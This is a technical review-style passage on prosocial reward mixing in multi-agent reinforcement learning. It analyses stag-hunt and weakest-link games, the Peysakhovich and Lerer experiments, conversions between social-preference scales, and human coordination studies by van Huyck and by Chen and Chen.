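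The running example falls outside their measure because Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which a player's cooperation raises the total reward whatever the others do. For a stag hunt this requires c + g > 2m, which is the condition for α* to be below 0.5. Their definition guarantees that s* is at least 1/2 with two players, but the same calculation gives s* = 0 for the running example. They argue that games in which cooperation can lower the total are better understood as a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to agents trained in games with many steps.

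A contract also works differently from prosocial mixing if only one agent takes part. An agent that gives away half its reward keeps the same preferences, because halving all its payoffs doesn't change which is largest. Its partner's incentives change, because the partner now gets part of the giver's reward. With one-sided mixing, the prosocial agent's objective changes and its partner's stays the same.

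Willis and colleagues concede that signing the contract is not rational for every belief a player might hold. Their example is Chicken, where a player who expects its partner to cooperate could earn 4 by defecting but would get only 3 under the contract. The objection is weaker in a stag hunt, where a player who expects joint hunting gets h with or without the contract because the two transfers cancel.

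Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, set a much weaker requirement. They add a fraction of the total reward to each player's payoff and define the selfishness level as the smallest fraction at which some equilibrium without randomised play maximises the total. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma the level is 1. For any generalized stag hunt it is 0, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium and its total reward, 2h, exceeds both c + g and 2m. It is also 0 for the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. A level of 0 means that self-interested players could remain at the best outcome, but it does not guarantee that they will reach it. Willis and colleagues similarly object that players who face several equilibria still have to select one.

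Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to maximise the total, but found the idea unpromising because it often gives an infinite level. In their example, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B remains an equilibrium however much weight they put on the total, because neither can improve anything by switching alone. But the stricter requirement would be informative for stag hunts. The level is infinite in the running example, where a lone hunter lowers the total. It is 1 in the stag hunt of Willis and colleagues, so any fraction above 1 removes joint foraging as an equilibrium.

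### Converting between the scales

Researchers write the same preferences in several ways. Some keep the agent's own reward at full strength and add β times its partner's, so the objective is Rᵢ + βRⱼ. Psychologists describe how people weigh their own and others' outcomes by an angle θ, called social value orientation, and its linear version is cos θ·Rᵢ + sin θ·Rⱼ. For two players, and for α below 1,

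s = 1 − α, β = α/(1 − α), θ = arctan(β).

Apt and Schäfer prove that their formulation, which adds a fraction t of the total, is equivalent to three others from earlier work on altruism, as long as α does not exceed 0.5. One of the three is the weighted sum that Peysakhovich and Lerer use, and the conversion is t = α/(1 − 2α). Another gives weight w to the group's average reward and 1 − w to the agent's own. With two players, w = 2α.

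| α | s | β | θ | t | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 26.6° | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33.7° | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 45° | unbounded | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 76.0° | none | none |
| 1 | 0 | unbounded | 90° | none | none |

The last two columns stop at equal weighting because an agent that values the total still counts its own reward at least as much as its partner's.

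Confusing α and β can change the outcome. In the running example, each agent needs α above 0.4. Setting β = 0.4 instead is equivalent to setting α = 0.29, which leaves the belief threshold at about 0.60 and foraging still risk-dominant. A correct conversion preserves the agent's preferences and thresholds, but not the size of the objective. Rᵢ + Rⱼ is twice the average of the two rewards, so plain gradient learning at a fixed step size moves twice as far at each update.

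### Why weights above one half can lower the total

The sum rule allows a single agent to supply a weight of just over 0.8, but such an agent makes sacrifices in which it loses more than its partner gains. At α = 0.8, it accepts any loss that gives its partner a gain more than a quarter as large. If two such agents each hold food worth 3 to its owner and 1 to the other, both give it away, and the total value falls from 6 to 2.

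In the running example, hunting raises the expected total reward only if the partner hunts with probability above 5/12, which is the threshold for an agent that weights both rewards equally. With α = 0.8, the threshold drops to 1/6. If the partner hunts 20% of the time, an agent with α = 0.8 therefore hunts. Hunting rather than foraging raises its partner's average reward from 0 to 1.2 but cuts its own from 1 to −2.8, so the total falls by 2.6 per round. Hunting can still raise the total over time if the partner learns to hunt as a result, but the loss recurs every round if the partner doesn't adapt.

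In games where α* is above 0.5, a weight high enough to make hunting strictly dominant always has this drawback. With c raised to 1.5, an agent with α = 0.95 hunts even with a partner who never does, and the pair earns −2.5 per round instead of the 2 it could have earned by foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of a similar problem in larger games, where a highly prosocial agent may needlessly harm itself in parts of the game that are not stag hunts.

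## What happened when two learning agents were trained this way

The calculations above assume that agents know the exact slope of their objective or update a single belief. In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer tested prosocial mixing on agents that learned from the rewards they received. They started with the two-by-two stag hunt, then used four games in which hunting and foraging take long sequences of moves. In each game they compared pairs with zero, one and two prosocial agents, setting α = 0.5 for every prosocial agent. Prosocial rewards generally increased coordination, but a single prosocial agent helped much more in some games than in others.

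### The matrix game

Peysakhovich and Lerer set h = 2 and c = m = 1, as in the running example, and varied g. The agents learned by policy gradient with softmax probabilities, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam is an optimizer that rescales each step based on the size of recent gradients. Each pair started from random policies and played 400 rounds. The results are averages over the last 50 rounds of 300 such pairs.

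Selfish agents did badly when the penalty for hunting alone was large. Making one agent prosocial raised the rate of joint hunting but did not guarantee it. Peysakhovich and Lerer found this almost as effective as making both agents prosocial. They graph the rates but give no figures for individual penalties.

One prosocial agent did almost as well as two, which is surprising because calculations with exact gradients show a clear gap. The table below gives the calculated share of starting points that lead to joint hunting, under the same assumptions as before.

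| g | No prosocial agent | One with α = 0.5 | Two with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 72% | 88% |
| −1 | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| −4 | 5.6% | 28% | 65% |

In these four cases, one prosocial agent produces 38% to 58% of the improvement that two produce. The starting policies may explain why this differs from the experiment. Untrained softmax agents often start close to 50:50, and two agents with α = 0.5 that start at exactly 50:50 learn to hunt whatever the penalty. The sum rule for risk dominance implies that one such agent is enough if g is above −1. With these starting policies, one and two prosocial agents would do equally well at mild penalties, but at g = −4 one should still do much worse than two.

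Training length may also matter. Adam usually changes a score by no more than about 0.01 per update, so an agent with one score for each action would need about 230 updates, all in the same direction, to go from hunting half the time to hunting 99% of the time. A selfish agent with a prosocial partner may first hunt less and then more, and 400 rounds could be too few for its behaviour to settle. The reported rates describe behaviour at the end of training, and some pairs might have kept changing if training had continued.

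### Four games with longer strategies

The other four are Markov games, in which each action changes the situation the agents face next. Three take place on a 5×5 grid, where two agents can move up, down, left or right.

In Markov Stag Hunt, the grid contains a stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant gets 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each gets 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. Plants and captured stags reappear elsewhere on the grid. At each time step, the stag moves toward the nearest agent, though it cannot catch one that keeps moving away.

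In Harvest, up to four plants grow on the grid at a time. Each plant starts young, may mature at any step, and may then die at any later step. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point and its partner gets nothing. When either agent picks a mature plant, both get 2 points. Waiting for a plant to mature is therefore like hunting the stag, and it is risky because the partner may pick the plant first. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied how long plants stayed young but kept their average lifetime at 20 steps.

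In Coordinated Escalation, one square lights up. If the agents step on it together, each gets 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. The streak continues as long as both follow the lights. If one agent leaves the path, the game ends and the other receives a penalty equal to a fixed multiplier times the length of the streak. Each step is still worth only 1 point, so the agents risk more each time for the same gain.

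The belief threshold rises as the streak grows. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, the multiplier is k, the streak has reached length T, and neither agent is penalized if both leave the path together. The next step is then a stag hunt with h = 1, c = m = 0 and g = −kT, so p* = kT/(1 + kT). With k = 1, a selfish agent must be at least 50% sure that its partner will cooperate after one step, 80% after four and 90% after nine. With α = 0.5, these thresholds halve to 25%, 40% and 45%. An agent that also counted the points from later steps would need less confidence in either case.

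Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the Atari game, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Both get 1 point for every hit. When a player misses, the opponent loses points in proportion to the number of hits so far, and the game ends. Peysakhovich and Lerer brightened a patch of the screen as the rally went on so that the agents could see how large the penalty had become.

In the grid games, the agents chose their moves using a convolutional neural network, the usual kind for processing images, with the board as input. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, updated the network after every 64 episodes. The Pong agents used A3C, which runs many copies of a game in parallel, to learn from screen images reduced to 42 by 42 pixels. All the agents started with random policies and learned by playing with each other.

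| Game | What the experimenters varied | Training | Reported effect of prosocial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Penalty for meeting the stag alone | 200,000 episodes | Weak overall, and little from one agent |
| Harvest | Share of a plant's life spent young | 200,000 episodes | One agent helps, but the effect is weak at extreme risk |
| Coordinated Escalation | Penalty multiplier | 500,000 episodes of up to 50 steps | Payoffs change smoothly with risk and prosociality |
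| Escalation Pong | Penalty multiplier | 380,000 games | Payoffs change smoothly with risk and prosociality |

In all four games, agents coordinated less when risk was higher and more when rewards were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer measured the payoff to the agent that a designer would control, so where making just one agent prosocial helped, that agent's own payoff rose too. They plotted average payoffs over training with standard errors but did not state how many pairs they trained on each game, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

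Whether behavior changes smoothly or abruptly depends on the strategies available. In the two Escalation games, agents can cooperate for three steps, or ten, or thirty, and each of these is a possible equilibrium, so a little more prosociality can lengthen the streak a little. In Markov Stag Hunt, the strategies that matter are always hunting and never hunting, and in Harvest they are always waiting and never waiting, so a pair tends to end up at one extreme or the other.

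### Why one agent was enough in Harvest but not in Markov Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the contrast to what untrained agents experience. In Harvest, agents that wander at random often step on mature plants, especially if plants spend most of their lives mature, so they learn early that mature plants are worth more. Once one agent has learned to wait, more plants survive to maturity, and its partner can easily learn to wait too.

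In Markov Stag Hunt, an untrained agent usually meets the stag alone. The stag moves toward the nearest agent, and the other agent would reach the same square at the same moment only by chance. The agent that meets the stag loses points and learns to avoid it. According to Peysakhovich and Lerer, even a prosocial agent learns this if its partner is selfish. When both are prosocial, each also has a reason to join a partner that the stag is about to attack.

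Making one agent prosocial changes little at this stage, as a rough calculation shows. If both agents were equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, an agent on the stag's square would find the other agent there only 4% of the time. With a penalty of 1, a selfish agent stepping on the stag would get 0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 1 = −0.76 on average. An agent with α = 0.5 counts only half of its own injury, which raises the average to −0.28. Stepping on the stag still looks worse than stepping on an empty square. It would look better only if the penalty were below about 0.2 for the selfish agent or 0.4 for the prosocial one. The true limits are probably lower, because the pursuit makes it less than 4% likely that the other agent is there too.

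The incentives differ between the two games as well. Suppose two agents in Harvest stand beside a single young plant that is sure to mature if both wait, and each has an even chance of getting it if both grab. In the notation of the matrix game, h = 2, c = 1, m = 0.5 and g = 0. A selfish agent does better by waiting if it thinks its partner will wait with a probability above 1/3, and α* is 0.5. At the weight used in the experiments, waiting is therefore never worse than grabbing, whatever the partner does. In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 whether or not the partner is hunting, so c = m and an agent would need α = 1. The single-plant example makes Harvest look safer than it is, because it ignores the time spent waiting and the plants that die before anyone picks them. Both problems are serious if plants are mature for only a step or two, which may be why prosocial rewards had little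 effect in the riskiest version.

Harvest and Markov Stag Hunt thus differ in both incentives and ease of discovery, so comparing them cannot separate their effects. In their two-page 2018 summary, Peysakhovich and Lerer report that a single prosocial agent can help in these larger games, but they do not mention that Markov Stag Hunt is the exception.

### When agents never discover the better outcome

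A variant of Markov Stag Hunt gives clearer evidence about whether agents discover stag hunting. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away from the agents, the agents never learned to hunt it. They attribute this to exploration, since two agents moving at random are very unlikely to land on a fleeing stag at the same time. They add that this happened even with "reasonably large gore penalties", but a large penalty discourages hunting anyway, so a small one would have been a better test.

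A policy gradient learner estimates its slope from the episodes it has played. If no episode includes a joint catch, the 5 points for catching the stag have no effect on the estimate. Prosocial mixing cannot change this, because it only reweights rewards that one of the agents has received. Training for 200,000 episodes in batches of 64 gives 3,125 updates. If untrained pairs caught the stag by chance at a hypothetical rate of once per 10,000 episodes, training would include about 20 catches, and at least 3,105 of the updates would include none. The agents would find plants in nearly every episode, and as they learned to seek them out, they would explore less of the rest of the grid.

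This difficulty does not appear in the matrix game, because hunting is a single action there. Two agents that each hunt half the time hunt together in a quarter of all rounds, so they experience the reward for joint hunting from the start. In a larger game, the agents may never discover that reward, even if the belief threshold is low. If the stag flees, a designer would have to help them discover it, for example by starting some episodes with both agents next to the stag.

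Starting positions did matter in a smaller grid game. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents trained on a 4×4 grid with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Ordinary agents that started near the hares learned very early in training to catch hares alone, and never learned to cooperate. Agents with guilt aversion, a dislike of letting down a partner's expectations, learned to cooperate whether they started near the hares or near the stag. Guilt aversion is a different social preference from reward mixing, so this finding supports the 2017 results only indirectly, but it suggests that changing agents' preferences can overcome an unfavourable start when the stag is still within easy reach.

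Poor exploration can prevent joint hunting even when the payoffs favour it. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two agents that have no prosocial reward, do not know the payoffs, and are equally likely to choose stag or hare at the start. After each round, an agent becomes more likely to repeat its action, in proportion to the payoff that action has produced so far. In the main comparison, hunting the stag together has 4 times the payoff of hunting the hare, and hunting the stag alone has a payoff of zero. The belief threshold for this game is 1/4, so exact gradient learning from the same starting point would lead to the stag. But when the agents learned as fast as the model allows and made no mistakes, they settled on the stag in only about half of the runs.

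These agents settled on an action too early. In the first round, the chance that both chose the stag was only 1/4, while choosing the hare always earned something and so always became more likely afterwards. When both agents learned at a tenth of the maximum rate, about 90% of runs ended with the stag. Occasional mistakes also helped, and results were best when about 20% to 30% of an agent's actions were the opposite of the one it had selected. Neither change altered the game's payoffs. But the learning rule is unusual because it never makes an action less likely after a bad result, so the exact percentages may not carry over to policy gradient methods.

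### Replications and later uses of the games

No known study has independently replicated the two-player prosocial results, although several researchers have reused the games. In the closest work, an undergraduate thesis from Drew University titled *The Evolution of Trust*, Nesterov-Rappoport (2022) rebuilt the three grid games as open-source software and trained agents on them. All the agents maximized their own rewards, so the thesis provides a comparison for the selfish condition but does not test prosocial mixing.

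Nesterov-Rappoport first trained simple Q-learning agents on the matrix game. The agents converged to joint hunting in about 15% of runs of the "low risk" version and in none of the "high risk" version. The two versions may not differ in risk, although the result appears to agree with the 2017 finding that more risk means less coordination. The low-risk payoffs are 0.45 for joint hunting, 0.43 for foraging beside a hunter and 0.08 for joint foraging. The high-risk payoffs are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20. If a lone hunter gets 0, a payoff missing from the thesis's list of settings, p* is 0.8 in both versions, but the factor h + m − g − c in front of the slope is 0.10 in the low-risk version and 0.25 in the high-risk version. Agents in the high-risk version would then gain more from each correct response to an unreliable partner, so they may stop hunting sooner.

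Nesterov-Rappoport used deep Q-networks for the grid games, in which a neural network estimates the rewards. In the stag hunt, plants were worth 1 and a joint catch 5, as in the original, and the penalty for meeting the stag alone was 0.5 or 1. With the smaller penalty, the agents learned to gather plants and avoid the stag within about 250 episodes. Their reward levelled off at around 100 per episode, which Nesterov-Rappoport considered too high for plants alone and attributed to occasional joint catches. With the larger penalty, the reward began to climb again halfway through training, and the best episodes passed 200. Nesterov-Rappoport concluded that these agents had started to seek out the stag.

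A larger penalty thus coincided with more hunting, the opposite of the 2017 pattern. Nesterov-Rappoport suggests that risk might sometimes make cooperation more attractive, but presents one training curve for each penalty and warns that outcomes depend heavily on chance. The second pair may therefore have been luckier in discovering the stag.

Selfish agents also did well in the other two games. In Harvest, they gradually learned to wait for plants to mature, and their reward settled at about 80 per episode. In the low-risk version of Escalation, they made almost no progress for about 15,000 episodes. Over the next 5,000, their average reward rose to 50, and their best streaks lasted for most of the 100-step game. Someone who stopped the run at 15,000 episodes would have concluded that selfish agents could not coordinate. In an experiment that short, a prosocial reward that only sped up learning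 would appear to change the final outcome.

Later versions of the grid game differ from the original in ways that affect comparisons. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) adapts both the 2017 game and Nesterov-Rappoport's version of it for agents trained by PPO. It sets the reward at 25 for a joint catch, 2 for a plant and −1 for meeting the stag alone. In a one-shot game with these payoffs, p* is only 3/26, or about 0.12, so a selfish agent already has good reason to hunt even with an unreliable partner. Prosocial mixing could therefore do little to improve incentives in this setting, and any failure to hunt would more likely come from problems with exploration.

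*Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Markov Stag Hunt to study shields, which are logical rules that restrict what agents do while they learn. In its version, the probability that the stag moves toward the nearest agent is adjustable. Experimenters could test the 2017 explanation by training pairs with one prosocial agent at progressively lower probabilities. If the stag's pursuit is what keeps a single prosocial agent from helping, that agent should help more as the probability falls.

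Research from 2025 and 2026 has taken other approaches. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* trains pairs of agents on a 9×9 grid but varies their risk aversion rather than their concern for each other. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) is closer to prosocial mixing but uses a mathematical model without trained agents. In its stag hunt, joint cooperation pays 1, joint defection 0, cooperating alone −0.6 and defecting against a cooperator 0.9. Universal defection is stable when the model's "alignment" parameter η is 0.2 and unstable when it is 0.8. The condition for instability is −0.6 + 0.9η > 0, or η > 2/3. One would get the same condition if each player added η times its partner's payoff to its own, and on that reading the threshold corresponds to α = 0.4. The formula for α* gives the same value, 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, so the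 model is consistent with the theory behind the 2017 experiments but does not test their training results.

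## Groups larger than two

If a hunt fails when anyone stays away, each agent has to trust all the others to join, which becomes harder with every additional hunter. Prosocial mixing lowers how confident an agent must be that the others will join before it hunts. But in the running example, if three or more agents start out undecided, they end up foraging even when they share all their rewards.

### A hunt that needs everybody

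Suppose N agents each choose between hunting and foraging. If all of them hunt, each gets h. Otherwise every hunter gets g and every forager gets m, so c = m as in the running example. Each agent maximises

U_i = (1 − w)R_i + w(R_1 + … + R_N)/N,

where w is the group weight. A selfish agent has w = 0, and w = 1 is a team reward. The agent's own reward appears in both terms, so its total weight is

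k = 1 − w + w/N,

and the other agents share the remaining 1 − k equally.

If at least one of the others forages, an agent that hunts loses m − g and changes nobody else's reward, so its objective falls by k(m − g). If all the others hunt, joining them gives everyone h, while staying away gives the agent m and the others g. Joining therefore raises the objective by h − km − (1 − k)g, which equals (h − g) − k(m − g). Let q be the chance that all the others hunt. Hunting is at least as good as foraging when

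q[(h − g) − k(m − g)] ≥ (1 − q)k(m − g),

which simplifies to

q ≥ q* = (m − g)(1 − w + w/N) / (h − g).

With N = 2 and w = 2α, this reduces to the two-player threshold for c = m. With five agents and the example's payoffs, q* is 5/6 for selfish agents and 1/6 under a team reward.

The threshold of 1/6 applies to the probability that all four of the others hunt. If they act independently and each hunts with probability y, that probability is y⁴. Each of them must then hunt with a probability of about 0.955 if the agent is selfish, or 0.64 under a team reward. If each hunts half the time, all four hunt only one time in 16, which is below the threshold, so five untrained agents learn to forage even if they share all rewards. The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes.

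| Agents | Chance that all the others hunt at 50:50 | How often each other agent must hunt, w = 0 | q* at w = 1 | How often each other agent must hunt, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.42 | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 91% | 0.28 | 53% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 95.5% | 0.17 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 98% | 0.08 | 76% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 98.7% | 0.06 | 81% |

A team reward divides q* by N, because each agent counts only 1/N of its own loss from a failed hunt. But each extra agent also halves the chance that undecided agents all hunt, so that chance shrinks faster than q* as the group grows. With five agents, h = 2 and m = 1, a team reward would lead from 50:50 to joint hunting only if g were above about 0.55, meaning that each hunter lost less than half a point in a failed hunt.

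Mixing helps more in a group that already cooperates most of the time. If each of the other four hunts 90% of the time, an agent needs a group weight of only 0.27 to prefer hunting. It needs 0.64 if they hunt 80% of the time and 0.89 if they hunt 70% of the time. At 60%, no weight up to 1 is enough. Joint foraging also remains an equilibrium at every weight, since a lone hunter injures itself and helps nobody.

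Random starting points give a similar result. Suppose five agents with a team reward follow exact gradients in small, equal steps. If their average probability of hunting is below 0.64, it falls, even when the five probabilities differ, because unequal probabilities with the same average make it less likely that all five hunt. If the starting probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their average exceeds 0.64 in just under 15% of cases. Fewer than 15% of starting points therefore lead to joint hunting, compared with 65% for two agents that share all rewards. For five selfish agents, the same argument gives an upper limit of about 1 in 200,000.

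A single prosocial agent has almost no influence in such a hunt. Even if it always hunts, each of the four selfish agents still needs a 5/6 probability that the other three will all hunt. Each of those three must therefore hunt 94.1% of the time, down only slightly from 95.5%.

### Stag hunts on a network

Group stag hunts don't always require everyone to cooperate at once. Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained groups of five agents that play stag hunts with their neighbours in a network, with 100 replicates. In the star network, a central agent is connected to four others, which are not connected to each other. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the probability that the whole group reached the payoff-dominant outcome. In the fully connected network, where all five agents are neighbours, a single prosocial agent had little effect on the result.

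A simplified version of the two networks helps explain the difference. Suppose each agent chooses one action for all its neighbours and earns the average of the resulting two-player payoffs. In the star, an outer agent's reward depends only on its own action and the centre's, so if the centre reliably hunts, the outer agents do best to hunt. In the fully connected network, a reliable hunter is only one of each agent's four neighbours. With the example's payoffs, the other three must still hunt 78% of the time for a selfish agent to benefit from hunting, compared with 83% for all four if they are equally unreliable.

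Prosociality also affects the central agent more strongly, because its action determines all of each outer agent's reward. An agent in the fully connected network determines only a quarter of each neighbour's reward. If both agents give equal weight to their own reward and to the average reward of the other four, the central agent hunts when its neighbours hunt more than 5/12 of the time, as in a pair. The agent in the fully connected network hunts only when its neighbours hunt more than 2/3 of the time. Five such agents in a fully connected network would therefore learn to forage from a 50:50 start, although two of them alone would learn to hunt.

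This last result depends on averaging the other agents' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer considered adding them up but chose the average, because with many other agents a sum would make an agent ignore its own reward for the common good. With a sum, the threshold in the fully connected network would fall from 2/3 to 5/12, and the central agent in the star would hunt even if its neighbours hunted only 1/6 of the time.

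The average protects the agent, but it also makes the agent refuse sacrifices that would help the group. An agent that gives equal weight to its own reward and to the average of four others accepts a loss of 1 only if the others gain at least 4 between them. With a sum, which amounts to a team reward, it would accept the loss for a total gain of 1. The average also gives each other agent less weight as the group grows, so an agent whose actions affect only one or two neighbours in a group of a hundred would behave almost selfishly. A sum avoids this, but it adds every other agent's noisy reward to the objective.

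### The weakest-link game

Peysakhovich and Lerer's other five-agent experiment used a weakest-link game, in which the lowest contribution determines what everyone receives. Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets

A × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

If the multiplier A is above 1, everyone does best when all choose an effort of 5, but any effort above the group's lowest is wasted. Even with a high A and all five agents prosocial, the groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium.

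The threshold for the five-agent hunt explains why. Raising one's effort by one level costs 1, and it pays A to every member if all the others have already chosen at least the new level. Otherwise it pays nothing. The benefit A is the same for everybody, so its value in the agent's objective doesn't depend on w. The cost falls on the agent alone and carries the weight k. Raising effort is therefore worthwhile when the chance that all the others are at or above the new level exceeds

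q* = (1 − w + w/N)/A.

For five agents, q* is 1/A if they are selfish and 1/(5A) under a team reward.

Suppose untrained agents are equally likely to choose any of the six levels. The chance that the other four agents all choose at least level 1 is 48%, falling to 20% for level 2, 6.3% for level 3, 1.2% for level 4 and less than 0.1% for level 5. With A = 5, a selfish agent would choose level 1. An agent that gives half its weight to the average reward of the others would choose level 2, and one with a team reward would choose level 3. An agent with a team reward would choose level 5 only if A were above 259.

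Once the agents have gathered around level 3, the chance that all the others are at level 4 or above is lower than at the start. If all five choose the same level, an agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own payoff and benefits nobody, so every shared level is an equilibrium at every weight up to w = 1. Prosocial rewards can raise the level at which a group gets stuck without bringing it to the highest level.

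### How people play weakest-link games

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, found the same difficulty in people. Their participants chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 0.2 times the group's lowest effort, minus 0.1 times their own effort, plus 0.6. Everyone gets 1.3 if all choose 7, and 0.7 if all choose 1. The experimenters varied the group size and the cost of effort, with these results, as Chen and Chen (2011) summarise them in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*:

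| Group size | Cost per unit of effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 0.1 | Most people at effort 1 after 10 rounds |
| 2 | 0.1 | Convergence to effort 7 |
| 14 to 16 | 0 | Convergence to effort 7 |

For a selfish player, an extra unit of effort costs 0.1 and returns 0.2 if everyone else matches it, so q* is one half whatever the group size. In a pair, the player must be at least 50% sure that one other person will match the effort, but in a group of 15, each of the 14 others must be about 95% likely to match it for the player to be 50% sure that they all will. When effort costs nothing, the threshold is zero and high effort is never worse than low effort, so even the large groups reached the highest effort level. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise argues that uncertainty about what others will do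 appears to drive the regularities in these experiments, and that traditional equilibrium refinements don't explain them.

Chen and Chen use a different criterion, based on work by Monderer and Shapley (1996). A potential function is a single function that rises whenever any one player gains by changing its own action. For a weakest-link game that pays a times the lowest effort and charges c per unit of own effort, the potential is

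P = a × (lowest effort) − c × (sum of all efforts).

If all n players choose effort x, the potential equals (a − nc)x. It is highest at maximum effort when c is below a/n and at minimum effort when c is above it. For 15 players with a = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.013, so the criterion correctly predicts low effort at a cost of 0.1 and high effort at a cost of zero. For a pair, the cutoff is 0.1, the same cost that van Huyck and colleagues used, so the criterion does not select either extreme, although the pairs reached maximum effort.

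The potential favours joint hunting when q* is below 1/N. A team reward always meets this condition, because its threshold is 1/N times (m − g)/(h − g), a fraction that is always below 1. With five agents in the running example, q* is 1/6, which is below 1/5, so the potential favours joint hunting even though a group that starts at 50:50 ends up foraging.

The two forecasts differ because they address different questions. Chen and Chen note that several learning rules, including one with random errors, lead to the equilibrium with the highest potential, which has the largest basin of attraction under those rules. The same does not hold for exact gradient learning, under which at most 15% of starting points lead five agents with a team reward to joint hunting. In a symmetric two-player game, a 50:50 start leads to the equilibrium with the highest potential. A designer cannot rely on this in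 a larger group and has to consider how the agents start and how much they explore.

### Group identity as a weight on others' payoffs

Chen and Chen wanted to know whether people who feel part of a group would coordinate on higher effort. They assume that a player gives weight v to the average payoff of the others and 1 − v to its own payoff. With two players, v is the prosociality weight α. With more players, v corresponds to a group weight of w = vN/(N − 1). They let v depend on whether the others belong to the player's group, and expect it to be highest for fellow members.

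In their game, a player gets the lowest effort minus c times its own effort. Caring about others leaves the benefit of a higher minimum unchanged and reduces the weighted cost of effort to c(1 − v), so the cost below which the potential favours high effort becomes

c* = 1/[n(1 − v)].

The experiment used pairs and a cost of 0.75, with efforts from 110 to 170. With these values, high effort has the higher potential if v exceeds 1/3. The risk-dominance formula for pairs gives the same threshold. Suppose the players consider only the two extreme efforts. Each gets 42.5 if both choose 170, and 27.5 if both choose 110. If one chooses 170 and the other 110, the first loses 17.5 and the second gets 27.5. This is a stag hunt with h = 42.5, c = m = 27.5 and g = −17.5, so high effort is risk-dominant if each player's weight exceeds (45 − 15)/90 = 1/3.

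Larger groups would need a much higher v. At the same cost of 0.75, the required v is 0.73 for five players and 0.91 for fifteen, equivalent to group weights of 0.92 and 0.98. Chen and Chen did not test these cases.

In total, 216 people, nearly all students at the University of Michigan, took part in 18 sessions of 12. In some sessions, participants drew envelopes that assigned them to a red or a green group of six. In half of these sessions, the draw was the only step meant to create a group identity. In the other half, participants also studied five pairs of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, then had ten minutes to work out who had painted two more while chatting online with their own group. Control participants had no groups, and some solved the same puzzle alone. Everyone then played 50 rounds of the effort game, with random pairs in each round. In sessions with groups, partners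 always came from the same group or always from different groups, depending on the session.

| Treatment | Estimated average effort |
|---|---|
| No groups | 139 |
| Envelope only, own group | 148 |
| Envelope only, other group | 150 |
| Puzzle and chat, own group | 163 |
| Puzzle and chat, other group | 139 |

Only people who chatted with their own group and then played with its members chose significantly higher effort than the controls. All three of their sessions converged toward 170. Their first-round choices did not differ significantly from the controls', so the difference emerged as they learned from each other's choices. We would expect this if greater concern for the partner enlarges the basin of the better equilibrium.

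Chen and Chen also estimated v by fitting a learning model to each session. The average was 0.83 in the three sessions with puzzle, chat and own-group partners, well above the predicted threshold of 1/3. But these estimates come from the same effort choices that the theory is supposed to explain. The estimates for the three sessions in which control participants solved the puzzle alone were 0.07, 0.87 and 0.00. People recruited in the same way and treated identically are unlikely to differ that much in how they value a stranger's payoff, so the estimates probably also reflect whether a session happened to begin well.

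Other mechanisms could have contributed to the higher effort. The number of questions a person had asked about the paintings was the only characteristic in the chat logs that significantly predicted effort toward fellow members. Others answered 94% of these questions, and Chen and Chen suggest that people who had received help felt obliged to return it. Participants matched within their own group also had only 5 possible partners, compared with 11 in the control sessions. Chen and Chen acknowledge that a smaller pool might have led people to care more about each partner. It would also make it easier for a few people who chose high effort to influence the rest.

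Chen and Chen's result did not hold up in its first direct replication. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) reports replications of 18 published experiments, including theirs, of which 11 again produced a significant effect in the original direction. In the replication of Chen and Chen's experiment, in Singapore, participants read the instructions for the effort game on their own screens instead of hearing them read aloud, so they could not be sure that everyone had received the same information. When the instructions were read aloud in later sessions, the advantage of playing within one's own group returned at one Singapore university and was weaker at another. Concern for others may therefore help people coordinate only if they also have good reason to think that the others understand the game as they do.

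## Team rewards, credit assignment and lazy agents

A team reward (w = 1, or α = 0.5 for a pair) gives every agent the same sum or average of everyone's rewards. Designers of cooperative systems often start with one because they want to raise the group's total, and because no agent can then gain from another's loss. But the agents can still settle on a poor outcome, and each finds it harder to learn which of its actions helped. Some experimenters have got better results by sharing only part of the reward.

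### Common interests with more than one equilibrium

A team reward ends exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma that Babes and colleagues used, a selfish player defects. Under a team reward, both players try to maximize their combined payoff, which is 2 if both defect, 4 if one cooperates and 6 if both cooperate, so each player cooperates whatever the other does.

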